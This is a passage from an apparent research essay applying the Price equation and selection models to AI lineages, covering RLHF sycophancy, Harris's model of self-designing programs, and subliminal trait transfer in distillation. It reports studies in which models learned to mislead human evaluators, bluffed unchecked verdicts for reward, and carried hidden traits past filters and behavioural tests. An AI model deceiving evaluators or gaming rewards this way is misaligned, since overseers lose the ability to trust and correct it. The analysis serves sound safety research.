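| Training lowers flattery by 2 points | +10 | −2 | 50% | 48% |
| Training raises it by 15 points | +10 | +15 | 50% | 65% |
| Training lowers it by 15 points | +10 | −15 | 50% | 35% |
| One chatbot at 60%, training lowers it by 15 points | 0 | −15 | 60% | 45% |

The forecast is reasonably accurate when inherited learning is weak. When learning pushes in the same direction as selection, the forecast gets the direction right but underestimates the change, by more than half in the table. Learning that pushes different successors in different directions also adds little error, because the changes mostly cancel in the average.

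A selectionist model can also predict quite well whose chatbots will dominate the market while being badly wrong about how often chatbots will flatter. In each of the two-variant cases, B's descendants make up three quarters of the next generation, whatever the training does to their flattery.

We also can't infer the cause of a trend from the trend alone. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each new singer learning from five singers in the previous generation. In one version, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, and learners copied without bias. In another, learners chose teachers at random but tended to forget the surprising parts of songs. In a third, singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners simplified the songs by more than enough to offset this. Songs became simpler in all three versions, and the graphs look almost identical.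 Similarly, a steady rise in flattery across chatbot generations could come from selection for flattery, from biased learning, or from biased learning that outweighs selection against flattery.

Variation matters as well as the size of the transmission term. If a million copies of one chatbot have the same weights, instructions and memory, selection among them can't change the average, however unevenly people use them. The copies might begin to vary once each keeps its own notes.

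### Too many parents

To use the Price equation, we need to know which successor came from which parent, and this is often unclear for AI systems. Suppose a company distils chatbot A, which flatters in 20% of its answers, and chatbot B, which flatters in 60%, into one new chatbot that flatters in 40%. If we count the parents equally, the selection and transmission terms are both zero. If we decide that B supplied 70% of the influence, the selection term becomes +8 percentage points and the transmission term must be −8 because the average is unchanged, even though the observed behaviour is the same in both cases.

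*A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) gives a version of the Price equation in which a successor can have any number of parents, each with a fractional weight. Using it requires finding those weights, and Borgstede admits that cultural influence will often be hard to measure. An obvious candidate is the share of training examples that came from each parent, but this could be a poor measure if a few striking examples had more effect than thousands of dull ones.

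The effects of selection and inherited learning are hardest to separate when models learn from the public internet. People repost some machine-written texts and ignore others, so later models learn from text that selection has already shaped. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) shows that a model trained to predict the next word of such text will reproduce the pattern left by selection if it is flexible enough to represent that pattern, even if it doesn't repeat the selection itself. Godfrey-Smith's remark, quoted by Nettle, that with too many parents there are no parents at all fits this case, because the model's parents are everyone who wrote the text.

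Two agents can also influence each other, as when both keep revising a shared file of notes, and then neither is the parent of the other. We could instead treat versions of the notes as the population, since a later version can't affect an earlier one, but the result would describe change in the notes rather than in the agents.

### Learning that nobody inherits

Selectionist models can also work for systems that learn a lot, because the transmission term contains only what successors receive. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) separates heritable learning, in which a system passes on what it has learned, from nonheritable learning, in which it passes on only what it started with.

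Machine learning methods differ in whether they pass on learned weights. In model-agnostic meta-learning, a program trains a network on a task, tests it, and then discards the learned weights. The program uses the test result only to improve the starting weights, so that future training works better. In a deep Q network, which learns which actions bring rewards, the program periodically copies the learned weights over an older version of the network, and training continues from there. Frank compares this copying to the Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits.

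A chatbot that learns during conversations but forgets afterwards is closer to the meta-learning case. Its learning may well affect whether people keep it, and so contribute to selection, but each successor starts without what it learned. If the company saves what it learned for the next version, the same learning enters the transmission term. Gabora's claim that acquired change overwhelms selection is then about the relative sizes of the two terms, and the equation doesn't guarantee that either will be larger.

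### Learning as selection among answers

A selectionist can reasonably reply that the company trained its chatbots by making some answers more likely and others less likely, which looks a lot like selection within each chatbot. If so, the change counted in the transmission term is also due to selection.

The transmission term of the Price equation contains the change within each lineage. We can treat each lineage as a population of its own and apply the equation again to that change. Frank calls this a recursive expansion, and biologists use it to study selection between and within groups.

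Before training, 60 of 100 typical answers from variant B flatter and 40 don't. After training, 45 flatter and 55 don't. Flattering answers have become 0.75 times as common, and the others 1.375 times as common. No answer has itself become more or less flattering, so there is no transmission among answers, and the whole drop of 15 points is selection. The same holds for A, whose flattering answers fall from 20 in 100 to 5. The total change is therefore +10 points from selection among chatbots and −15 from selection among answers, with no remainder.

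In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) worked this out for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scored answers. Their population consists of prompts paired with answers, and an answer's relative success is its new probability divided by its old one. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so for such traits the transmission term is zero. A trait can then spread without improving any score if it tends to occur in answers that score well. They call this "trait hitchhiking", and the term fairly describes what happened while OpenAI trained its playful style.

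Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, as it learned to solve multiple-choice arithmetic problems. The prompts included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Only correct answers earned a reward. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong hint shifted the model towards the suggested answer. Over 100 rounds of training, the changes in sycophancy they calculated from the equation closely followed the changes they measured in separate samples of answers.

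The experiment is a weak test of the equation because it used the answers' probabilities both before and after the update to calculate each change, which guarantees that the equation holds, apart from sampling error. Although the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the trait's spread, it does show that a developer can estimate the selection term from a manageable number of answers, which is useful for spotting a trait that is spreading unnoticed.

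Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, come closer to a forecast. They study training on human preferences, which aims to raise a model's reward without moving the model too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. These weights are known before training, so the change in behaviour can be calculated from them.

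Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and agreeing answers get twice the weight of correcting ones. After training, the model agrees in 0.4/1.2, or 33%, of its answers. If it had agreed in only 0.1% of them, the same weights would have raised the rate to 0.2%. This kind of training therefore adds very few agreeing answers when a model already reliably resists false beliefs. Real training only approximates this calculation. More training also doesn't always push further in the same direction, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can dominate when selection is strong.

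### Whether gradient descent is selection

Reinforcement learning fits the reply well, since the model produces a range of answers and the scoring favours some of them. It is less clear that gradient descent, the procedure that changes the weights, fits too. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance, then moves all the weights a little in the direction of improvement.

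Frank shows that natural selection and learning have the same mathematical form. In both, the change equals a force multiplied by a metric, plus terms for bias and noise. The force is the slope of performance, and the metric sets how far the system moves in each direction. Under natural selection, the metric is the variation in the population. As the population concentrates around a single point, the mathematics becomes that of a single set of weights, and other quantities replace variation as the metric. In plain gradient descent, the metric is a constant.

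For forecasting, the decisive difference seems to me to be that natural selection needs variation and gradient descent does not, even though they share the same mathematics. A population of identical finches can't respond to selection, whereas gradient descent can improve a single network when there are no alternative sets of weights to leave successors. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some forms of reinforcement learning follow the equations for competing replicators, but that other forms don't do so automatically.

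Even among answers, calling a change "selection" can obscure its cause. All of a model's answers come from the same weights, so rewarding one answer also changes the probability of others that nobody scored. That is how goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. Measured by probabilities, the goblin answers in ordinary conversations left more successors, but they did so because they resembled answers that had scored well elsewhere. This is more like learning a habit than like competition between answers.

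Imitation can also be mistaken for selection. If developers train a model on flattering examples that people wrote, an answer that the model would have given once in a billion times might become common. In the equation, this would count as an enormous success for a rare variant, even though the developers supplied the answer.

The equation covers so many processes that the label "selection" can mean very little. Borgstede treats reinforcement in a single animal as selection among its past behaviours, and also treats evaporation as selection, because the fastest molecules leave a liquid and the average energy of the rest falls. Both are correct applications, so we learn little about a chatbot just from knowing that it undergoes selection in this sense.

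### From answers to motives

Some AI safety researchers apply internal selection to motives as well as answers. In the behavioural selection model, a neural network contains many patterns of computation that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. A tendency to seek high scores would therefore gain influence, as would any other pattern that reliably led to high scores.

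Thinking of training as selection is helpful, but it leaves a lot open. Suppose one coding model wants to follow instructions, a second wants high scores, and a third wants to be released so that it can pursue some later goal. If all three write the same code during training, they get the same scores, so the selection term for motives is zero. Which motive a model ends up with then depends on things like what it learned before and which motives are easiest for a network to represent. Where the scoring is faulty, selection may even work against the motive the developers intended, because a model that exploits the faults will score higher.

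Developers' tests of finished models add another round of selection, but only against motives that show themselves in the tests.

In the example of the two chatbots, the forecast that flattery would spread because flattering chatbots get copied was still wrong by 15 points, even if we call those points "selection among answers". To predict them, the forecaster would have needed to know which answers the company rewarded, not which chatbots the customers preferred. Forecasts of selfish AI that rest on competition between systems have the same problem. Selection inside the systems supports those forecasts only if it favours the same traits.

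### What the equation cannot predict

The Price equation divides a change into parts after it has happened, but it doesn't predict how large those parts will be. To calculate the parts for the chatbots, we had to know how many successors each one left and how much those successors flattered, which was already enough to work out the new average without the equation. The parts could be different next year, because the company might train harder or not at all.

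Critics have therefore called the equation empty, and compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that somebody learning the game needs to be told this. Both sides have a point. The equation defines selection in a way that works for finches, songs and chatbots alike, but predicting change also requires a model of each term. The Grants, for example, used a separate estimate of heritability to calculate how far the finches' beaks would shrink.

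The terms don't identify causes either. B may have left more successors because it was cheaper, and just happened to flatter more. The selection term would still be +10, but B wouldn't lose customers if the flattery were trained out of it. Luck can also produce a selection term, especially with only two variants. Gardner removes this random drift by using each variant's expected number of successors instead of the actual number, but that requires estimating what might have happened.

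Experiments can separate these possibilities better than records can. Nettle describes a study by Eriksson and Coultas of why disgusting stories spread. They measured which stories people chose to read and, separately, how people changed a story when they retold it. Both the choices and the changes favoured disgust. An AI company could similarly offer customers two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much they flatter. Separately, it could check how much each successor flatters before and after it learns from its predecessor's answers.

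## A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

To predict a change with the Price equation, we need a rule for how successors will differ from their parents, and nobody knows that rule for AI systems that design their own successors. In April 2026 Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, worked out how much he could prove without knowing the rule.

### Programs on a branching tree

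In standard models of genetic evolution, mutations are small, random and roughly reversible. One mutation changes a letter of DNA, and a later one may change it back. With a finite number of genotypes, the population settles into a fixed mixture, in which the fittest genotype isn't necessarily the most common. If nearly every mutation ruins a very fit genotype, a less fit one whose mutants are almost as fit as it is can outcompete it. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

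Harris expects self-designing AI to change in much bigger steps and in only one direction. A program may design a successor that has little in common with it. The number of possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits, so a lineage will practically never return to an earlier design. He therefore places programs on an ever-branching tree, with branches from each program to the successors it might design. Here "design" means that a computer runs the program and the output is another program, which implies no intention.

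Two quantities determine what happens:

- *Q* is the probability that a program designs a particular successor. It depends on the program, and people can't set it.
- *f* is the program's fitness, meaning the computing resources that people allocate to its descendants. They might base this on test scores or on their own judgement.

The amount of a program in the next generation equals the amount of its parent, multiplied by the parent's fitness and by the probability that the parent designs that program.

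In Harris's simplest branching example, the first program has a fitness of 1. Every program has two possible successors, each with a probability of one half. One is fitter than its parent and the other is less fit by the same amount, which halves with each generation.

| Generation | Fitness of each program (share of the population) | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (100%) | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 (50%), 1.5 (50%) | 1 |
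| 2 | 0.25 (12.5%), 0.75 (12.5%), 1.25 (37.5%), 1.75 (37.5%) | 1.25 |

The program with a fitness of 0.5 contributes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 to each of its successors, and the one with a fitness of 1.5 contributes 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375 to each of its own. Mean fitness doesn't rise in the first step, because there is only one parent, but it rises by 0.25 in the second. This increase comes entirely from selection, since each program's successors are on average exactly as fit as their parent.

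### The lineage exponent

A program's long-run success also depends on how well its descendants design their own descendants. Suppose program A and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 3. Over three generations, one unit of A grows to 2, 4 and then 8 units, while one unit of B grows to 1, 3 and then 9. B overtakes A in the third generation, although it had half as many units as A after the first.

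Harris measures this with the lineage exponent. If one unit of program *n* has *Z*ₙ(*s*) units of descendants after *s* generations, its lineage exponent is

*g*ₙ = lim *Z*ₙ(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* → ∞.

A lineage's exponent is the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run, where the average is a geometric mean. A's exponent is 2 and B's is 3. If a lineage's mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4, the lineage quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. Some lineages have no exponent because the average does not converge, and Harris then works with upper and lower limits.

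A program can't have a higher exponent than its ancestor, because all its descendants are the ancestor's descendants too. In the branching example, a program's exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. The first program has an exponent of 2. In generation 2, the program with a fitness of 1.75 still has an exponent of 2, but the one with a fitness of 1.25 has an exponent of only 1.5. Although the latter makes up 37.5% of its generation and has exactly average fitness, its descendants' share of the population will shrink toward zero. Harris calls this winnowing. In the long run, the only programs with surviving descendants are those on the line that took the fitter branch every time.

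The model does not guarantee that fitness will improve. Suppose each program can design only one successor, and the fitnesses along this unbranched line are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. People allocate fewer and fewer resources to the programs, but there are no rival programs to receive those resources instead. Each program in turn therefore makes up 100% of the population, and mean fitness falls towards zero. Fisher's theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only when successors match their parents. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI to design successors worse than itself, but a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a better design.

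### Locked copies

An obvious safeguard is for programs to sometimes propose themselves as successors. Harris's version of this, called η-preservation (η is "eta"), requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself, such as an exact copy.

This is a weak safeguard, because the copy goes on to redesign itself. If a program with a fitness of 1 copies itself 10% of the time, and each copy does the same, only one part in 100,000 of the original is left after five generations. Harris proves that the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness can't fall below η times the best reachable fitness. When η is 10%, this lower bound is only a tenth of the best reachable fitness, and mean fitness may rise and fall for ever.

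The stronger condition is η-locking. Every program must have at least a probability η of producing a *locked* copy, which is as fit as the original and only ever produces more copies of itself. With η at 10%, the declining line turns out very differently:

| Generation | Share of locked copies of the first program | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.41 |
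| 3 | 45% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 93% | 0.96 |

Harris proves that with η-locking, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value, *f*\*, whenever *f*\* is finite. Harris first chooses a threshold *a* slightly below *f*\*, then divides the programs into two groups, locked copies with fitness above *a* and all others.

The first group includes the locked copies of some program with fitness above *a*. Their descendants never leave the group, so their number grows by a factor of more than *a* in every generation.

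The second group multiplies by at most *a*. This is clear for its programs with a fitness of *a* or less. Its other programs are unlocked and have a fitness above *a*, but at least a fraction η of their successors are locked copies, which belong to the first group. These programs therefore add at most (1 − η)*f*\* times their own amount to the second group, and (1 − η)*f*\* is less than *a* if *a* is close enough to *f*\*.

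The first group therefore outgrows the second until it makes up nearly the whole population, and mean fitness ends up at *a* or higher. Since we can choose *a* as close to *f*\* as we like, mean fitness converges to *f*\*.

The proof doesn't show that this will happen soon. Suppose *f*\* is 2, η is 1%, *a* is 1.99 and the best locked copies so far have a fitness of 1.995. The proof then guarantees only that their amount relative to the second group doubles about every 276 generations. That would take under two weeks for a program that redesigned itself every hour, but decades for a company that releases a few models a year.

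If fitness has no upper limit, the proof fails, because some later program will always be fit enough to make the second group multiply by more than *a*. Harris gives an example with a main line of ever-fitter programs. Of each main-line program's successors, 10% are locked copies, 1% are the next program on the line, and the other 89% are useless programs with a fitness of zero. If each main-line program is a thousand times as fit as the last, its successors far outnumber everything older, including the earlier locked copies. About 88% of the population is then useless in every generation, even though mean fitness grows without limit. People could prevent this by capping the resources that any program's descendants receive, but selection could then no longer favor one program over another once both had reached the cap.

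Even with a cap, convergence applies only to *almost* all of the population. If 99.99% of a million programs are close to the best, the other 100 are not. Harris points out that high average fitness is not reassuring if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe.

### Deception of human evaluators

Fitness in this model is what people give a program, which may differ from what the program is worth to them. Harris therefore supposes that a program can win resources either through genuine capability or by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the two contributions add up:

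*f* = *f*_C + *f*_D.

He also assumes that capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither more nor less likely to design a capable successor. With η-locking and bounded fitness, both then rise to their maximum. If capability can add up to 10 to fitness and deception up to 2, total fitness approaches 12 only when the programs are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

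This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. If deceiving people took effort that could have gone into capability, or if evaluators caught deceivers and cut off their resources, the fittest program might be an honest one. The size of the reward for deception determines how long the process takes. Suppose capability contributes 10 to a program's fitness. If deception adds 0.01, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs doubles about every 700 generations, but if it adds 1, the ratio doubles about every seven.

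There is good evidence that AI systems can gain by misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with automatic stand-ins for human judgement, then paid people to check the models' answers within a few minutes. The models barely improved at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. On questions about long passages, the share accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one stand-in and from 47% to 70% with another. On programming problems, it rose from 30% to 48%. The models had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

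So deception was rewarded, as Harris assumes, but capability did not rise along with it. This doesn't contradict his theorem, which concerns the very long run and does not specify which of the two rises first. The experiment also involved training single models, with no competition between self-designing programs.

Harris suggests that people should allocate resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. He accepts that programs might still find ways to score well without doing what people want, but thinks that selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. Wen and colleagues provide some support for this. When they rewarded programs only for passing every available test, an average of 34 per problem, the programs became more accurate and misled people far less when their answers were wrong.

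But automating the evaluation isn't enough. The stand-in that had produced the misleading programs was also automatic, since it ran the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose it to resemble people, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and it missed much the same errors.

An objective check can also leave gaps unrelated to imitating people. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether programs contained bugs. A model could call a program buggy and give an input that made the program fail, which a checker could confirm. Or it could call the program correct. No finite set of tests can fully confirm that verdict, and the experimenters deliberately rewarded it without checking. Let *r* be the reward for a confirmed bug, *p* the model's chance of finding a valid input when it tries, and *b* the reward for the unchecked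 verdict. On a buggy program, honesty has a higher expected reward than bluffing if *pr* > *b*.

One model succeeded 73.5% of the time (*p*), so its reward for a confirmed bug (*r*) had to be at least 1.36 times its reward for the unchecked verdict (*b*). No run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, but runs with *pr* well below *b* did. When *pr* was three times *b*, however, both of the code models that Bottman and Oblomkov tested called about half of the correct programs buggy. Objective criteria therefore have to reward checkable and uncheckable answers in the right proportion, which Harris's model doesn't address.

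Objective criteria also wouldn't remove misleading habits that come from elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues explain how training on human preferences can amplify sycophancy, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares several open models at successive stages of training and concludes that preference training plays only a secondary role. Most of the sycophancy appears to arise earlier, as the models learn to predict text and imitate example answers. If so, a developer who ignored human opinion entirely when choosing between models could still end up with sycophantic ones. In Harris's terms, setting *f*_D to zero stops selection from favouring deception but doesn't make selection act against it.

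### What selection needs to preserve

A locked copy resembles a protected germ line because it passes on exactly what it received, no matter how much other programs redesign themselves. In the declining line, locked copies keep the population from becoming useless through redesign. This supports Gabora's view that selection requires something to be preserved.

But selection can prevail in the end with much less preservation than Gabora requires. She says that inherited acquired change must be negligible compared with selection, whereas Harris's theorem holds for any fixed η above zero. If programs on the declining line had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a locked copy, and otherwise redesigned their successors, locked copies of the first program would still make up about two thirds of the population by the seventh generation.

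Gabora might reply that the end state fits her condition, because Harris proves that when fitness is bounded, locked copies eventually make up nearly the whole population, leaving hardly any redesign. That is fair, but the few programs that still redesign their successors can matter a great deal. In another of Harris's examples, the programs on a main line have fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each produces some locked copies. The unlocked programs shrink to a negligible share of the population, but their directed changes produce every improvement, and selection then spreads the locked copies of the better designs.

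Selection can work without locked copies. In the example with two successors per program, every program redesigns itself in every generation. Mean fitness still rises because fitter programs design fitter successors on average, which is all that Lewontin's heredity condition requires.

In *Creativity* (2018), Gabora writes that she knows of no way to avoid passing on acquired traits except a self-assembly code. A simpler way in software is to copy a file and forbid changes to it, as developers do when they store an old version of a model. Programs without this ban also have such a code, since each is a file that a computer can both run and copy, so the lineage's protection from change comes from the ban.

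Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a different model and also find that an unchanging lineage plays an important role. In each generation, one of two conditions occurs, and only the individuals prepared for it reproduce. A lineage therefore grows fastest if the fraction of its members prepared for each condition equals that condition's probability. The probability of one condition then rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the right proportions for the new probabilities and never changes. The rest belong to lineages that still have the old proportions.

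With selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the resulting loss in growth. If the others also learn, and pass on enough to close a tenth of their remaining gap each generation, it takes about 22 generations. Selection continues, but it has less and less effect as learning makes the two lineages more alike. This is close to what Gabora means when she says acquired change overwhelms selection.

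Inherited learning makes selection nearly irrelevant when the learners aim at the right target. If they aim at the wrong one, they settle on the wrong behaviour, and searching harder only gets them there sooner. Selection is then the only remedy in this model. It works because the unchanged lineage keeps growing faster than the learners, but it may be very slow. If the learners aim for 55% instead of 60%, the unchanged lineage gains only about 0.5% on them per generation, so it would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to half the population.

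### What the model leaves out

Harris calls his model "extremely simplified". It treats the population as infinitely divisible, so chance plays no part. In the model, a one-in-a-million chance of producing a locked copy guarantees some locked copies, but a company that runs a thousand programs would probably never see one. Even if each successor had a 10% chance of being a locked copy, a program with five successors would have a 59% chance of producing none. A developer who wants this protection would have to keep copies deliberately.

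The theorem also requires a locked copy to keep the same fitness forever. But real software loses value as users' needs change and attackers learn its weaknesses, so an old copy may be useless by the time anyone needs it.

People's behaviour in the model doesn't change in response to the programs either, although real evaluators might learn to spot deception. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models one such interaction, in which AI systems that benefit people receive help in return. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour. But if people don't direct their help accurately enough to the systems that benefited them, selection favours no helpfulness.

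The most serious omission in Harris's model is that the AIs never communicate. A discovery made in one lineage stays there, and the tree structure rules out merging two programs or borrowing part of another system's code, as developers often do. If one program in a thousand discovers a change that doubles its fitness, its descendants take about ten generations to make up half the population. Sharing could spread the change in one generation, which is one reason Boudry and Friederich expect change in AI to be far from Darwinian.

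Sharing of this kind drives Self-Other Reorganisation. Gabora and Steel say that their process could, in the extreme, work with a single entity. Harris's unbranched line shows that such an entity can change without selection, though it may get worse. But because his programs exchange nothing, his results can't show whether selection would still have much effect among AI systems that learn from each other.

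## What AI systems pass on to their successors

Harris's programs inherit only what a parent designs into them. Real AI systems draw on earlier ones in at least five ways. Developers train copied weights further, teach one model with another's answers, give an agent's notes to the next version, let agents rewrite their own code, and merge several models into one. To apply Gabora's test to each route, we need to know whether the changes a system acquires become part of what people copy to make the next system.

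### Weights as a self-assembly code

A model's weights can be used in both of the ways that Gabora requires of a self-assembly code. A computer runs the weights to produce answers, and a developer can copy them to another computer without running them. In this respect a language model is more like a finch than like a song learned by ear, which somebody has to sing before anybody else can learn it.

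An AI model's weights are something like a self-assembly code, but the match isn't perfect. Running them produces text, not another model, and Gabora rejects musical scores as self-assembly codes for the same kind of reason. Loading the weights into a computer arguably builds a working chatbot, much as DNA builds a body, and the text is only what the chatbot then does. Even on that view, the weights don't build the computer that runs them, whereas DNA also directs the building of the cell's own machinery.

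A bigger difference is that training changes the same numbers that the developer later copies, so the code can have both uses and still carry every acquired change. Gabora treats the loss of acquired traits as the sign of a self-assembly code, but an AI system can have such a code without losing those traits.

Whether an AI system passes on what it learns depends on how people run it. Suppose two chatbots start with identical weights. The first chatbot's weights stay fixed and its operator deletes every conversation, so it meets Gabora's condition that acquired traits are not passed on. The second fails that condition because its company retrains it each week on its own conversations.

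Gabora's definition of selection also requires random variation. Even the fixed chatbot doesn't fully satisfy it, because engineers design new variants on purpose. If every copy is identical, there are also no differences to select between. But if the company released 100 slightly different versions, kept their weights fixed and made more copies of the popular ones, a selectionist model would probably predict the mix of versions quite well.

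Companies can also store old versions. A stored file doesn't change while later models learn, so it can serve as the kind of protected copy that Harris's η-locking requires, if somebody keeps running it. If a new version flatters its users, the company can return to the previous one and train again from there, whereas a finch population can't restore the beaks it had before a drought.

### Further training of copied weights

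When developers copy a model and train the copy further, the successor starts with everything its parent learned, including things nobody noticed. It has one parent, which the developers choose. The copying adds no errors, but later training can overwrite earlier learning, so a trait may still fade.

Developers often leave the copied weights unchanged and train only an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the parent exactly. The acquired change is stored in its own file, so people can pass it on or leave it out. This separation is about as close as trained networks come to a Weismann barrier.

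A model may learn something its developers did not mean to teach, and its successor inherits that too. If the developers check the model only with the test they trained it on, they may see an excellent score and then copy a model that behaves badly in other situations.

### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation can pass a teacher model's unwanted traits to its student, even though the student never receives the teacher's weights and developers can filter the teacher's answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's trait from data unrelated to the trait, an effect they called "subliminal learning".

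The basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it out, goes like this:

1. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter throws out any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train a student on the remaining lists. The student is usually another copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats.
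5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Students often name the teacher's animal far more than the original model did. Nief and colleagues trained each student on 10,000 lists of numbers and asked 50 questions 100 times. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers with the best adapter size.

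The likely explanation is that a network stores many unrelated things in the same weights, so making it favour owls also slightly changes which numbers it produces. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a case where raising the probability of "owl" also raised the probability of "087", and where showing a model "087" could make it favour owls. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental links, so training it on the numbers also makes it more likely to favour owls. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, can't make the student do worse on the teacher's training objective.

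The transfer is fragile, however. Qwen's conversations normally begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction identifying the model. When Nief and colleagues trained the wolf student with this prompt and tested it without one, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. Another student reached 97.9% with a prompt calling the model ChatGPT, but dropped to 0.9% when tested with Qwen's own prompt. A love of dolphins didn't transfer at any adapter size, and Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, showed no effect.

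Changing the data can also stop the transfer. Most of the effect disappears when researchers exclude from training the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text eliminated the effect. But the order of the numbers doesn't always matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers with random draws that kept only how often the teacher used each one. After this change, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5% to 36% remained in models from another family, OLMo.

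Adapters may make the effect stronger or easier to find, but they aren't necessary for it. Nief and colleagues concluded that it comes from LoRA, a common way of training adapters, because the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer by training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

A teacher model can pass on a preference to a student with different starting weights, but the effect is usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any student in the control group did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, only 19% of students exceeded every control and the median increase was 0.8 points, though one student's preference rose by 61 points.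 Distilling into an unrelated model therefore gives developers much better protection on average, but doesn't guarantee that the preference won't transfer.

Even this protection may not extend to another kind of distillation that developers increasingly use. The student writes some text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word, which give the student much more information about what the teacher would have written. With this method, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of the signal came through the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though no animals appeared in the text.

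Students don't copy traits very precisely. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that they often become more likely to give answers related to the teacher's preference, as well as the preferred answer itself. A teacher's behaviour also doesn't fully predict what it passes on. Some of the teachers that Tang and colleagues trained to prefer bears had equally strong preferences but passed on quite different amounts, depending on where the preference appeared in the teachers' training documents.

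### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a hidden trait through a lineage of models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, filtered the lists of numbers it generated, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They then used that student's lists to train the next student, and continued for ten generations. Only the first teacher was trained on text about owls.

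The three teachers mentioned owls in every answer when asked to choose an animal. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The teachers' first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first step, each generation kept about 90% of the previous one's rate. If every step had kept 55.6%, as the first did, the tenth generation would have mentioned owls in about 0.3% of answers.

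These lineages aren't typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for producing lists that mostly passed the filter. Eight teachers were trained the same way and all had a perfect score for mentioning owls, but the share of their replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One of the teachers replied mostly in words, so its student had very little to learn from, and the preference died out.

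The trait could also survive without showing in behaviour. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as their teachers' had. Adding a student's difference to the original model made that model mention owls, even without the prompt. A developer who tests only behaviour could therefore approve a model that still carries the trait.

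A taste for owls is harmless, and it was unusually strong in these teachers, so we shouldn't assume that dangerous traits would pass as easily. But a filter on training data is an attempt to build a Weismann barrier, and the taste for owls got through this one for ten generations. OpenAI's filter on creature words might similarly leave some of the goblin habit in place, so it was sensible to remove the faulty scoring as well.

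### Notes, skills and tools

Agent memory is easier to inspect because people can read the notes. Suppose a travel agent program finds that an airline's website rejects surnames with hyphens, and records this in a file. If the operator gives the file to the next version, that version has the knowledge without any training. The file is copied exactly, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. A newer model might ignore the note, or might keep removing hyphens after the airline has fixed its website.

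Many agents can write to one file, so a successor that reads it may have hundreds of parents. The agents determine what goes into the file, but the operator decides whether to keep it.

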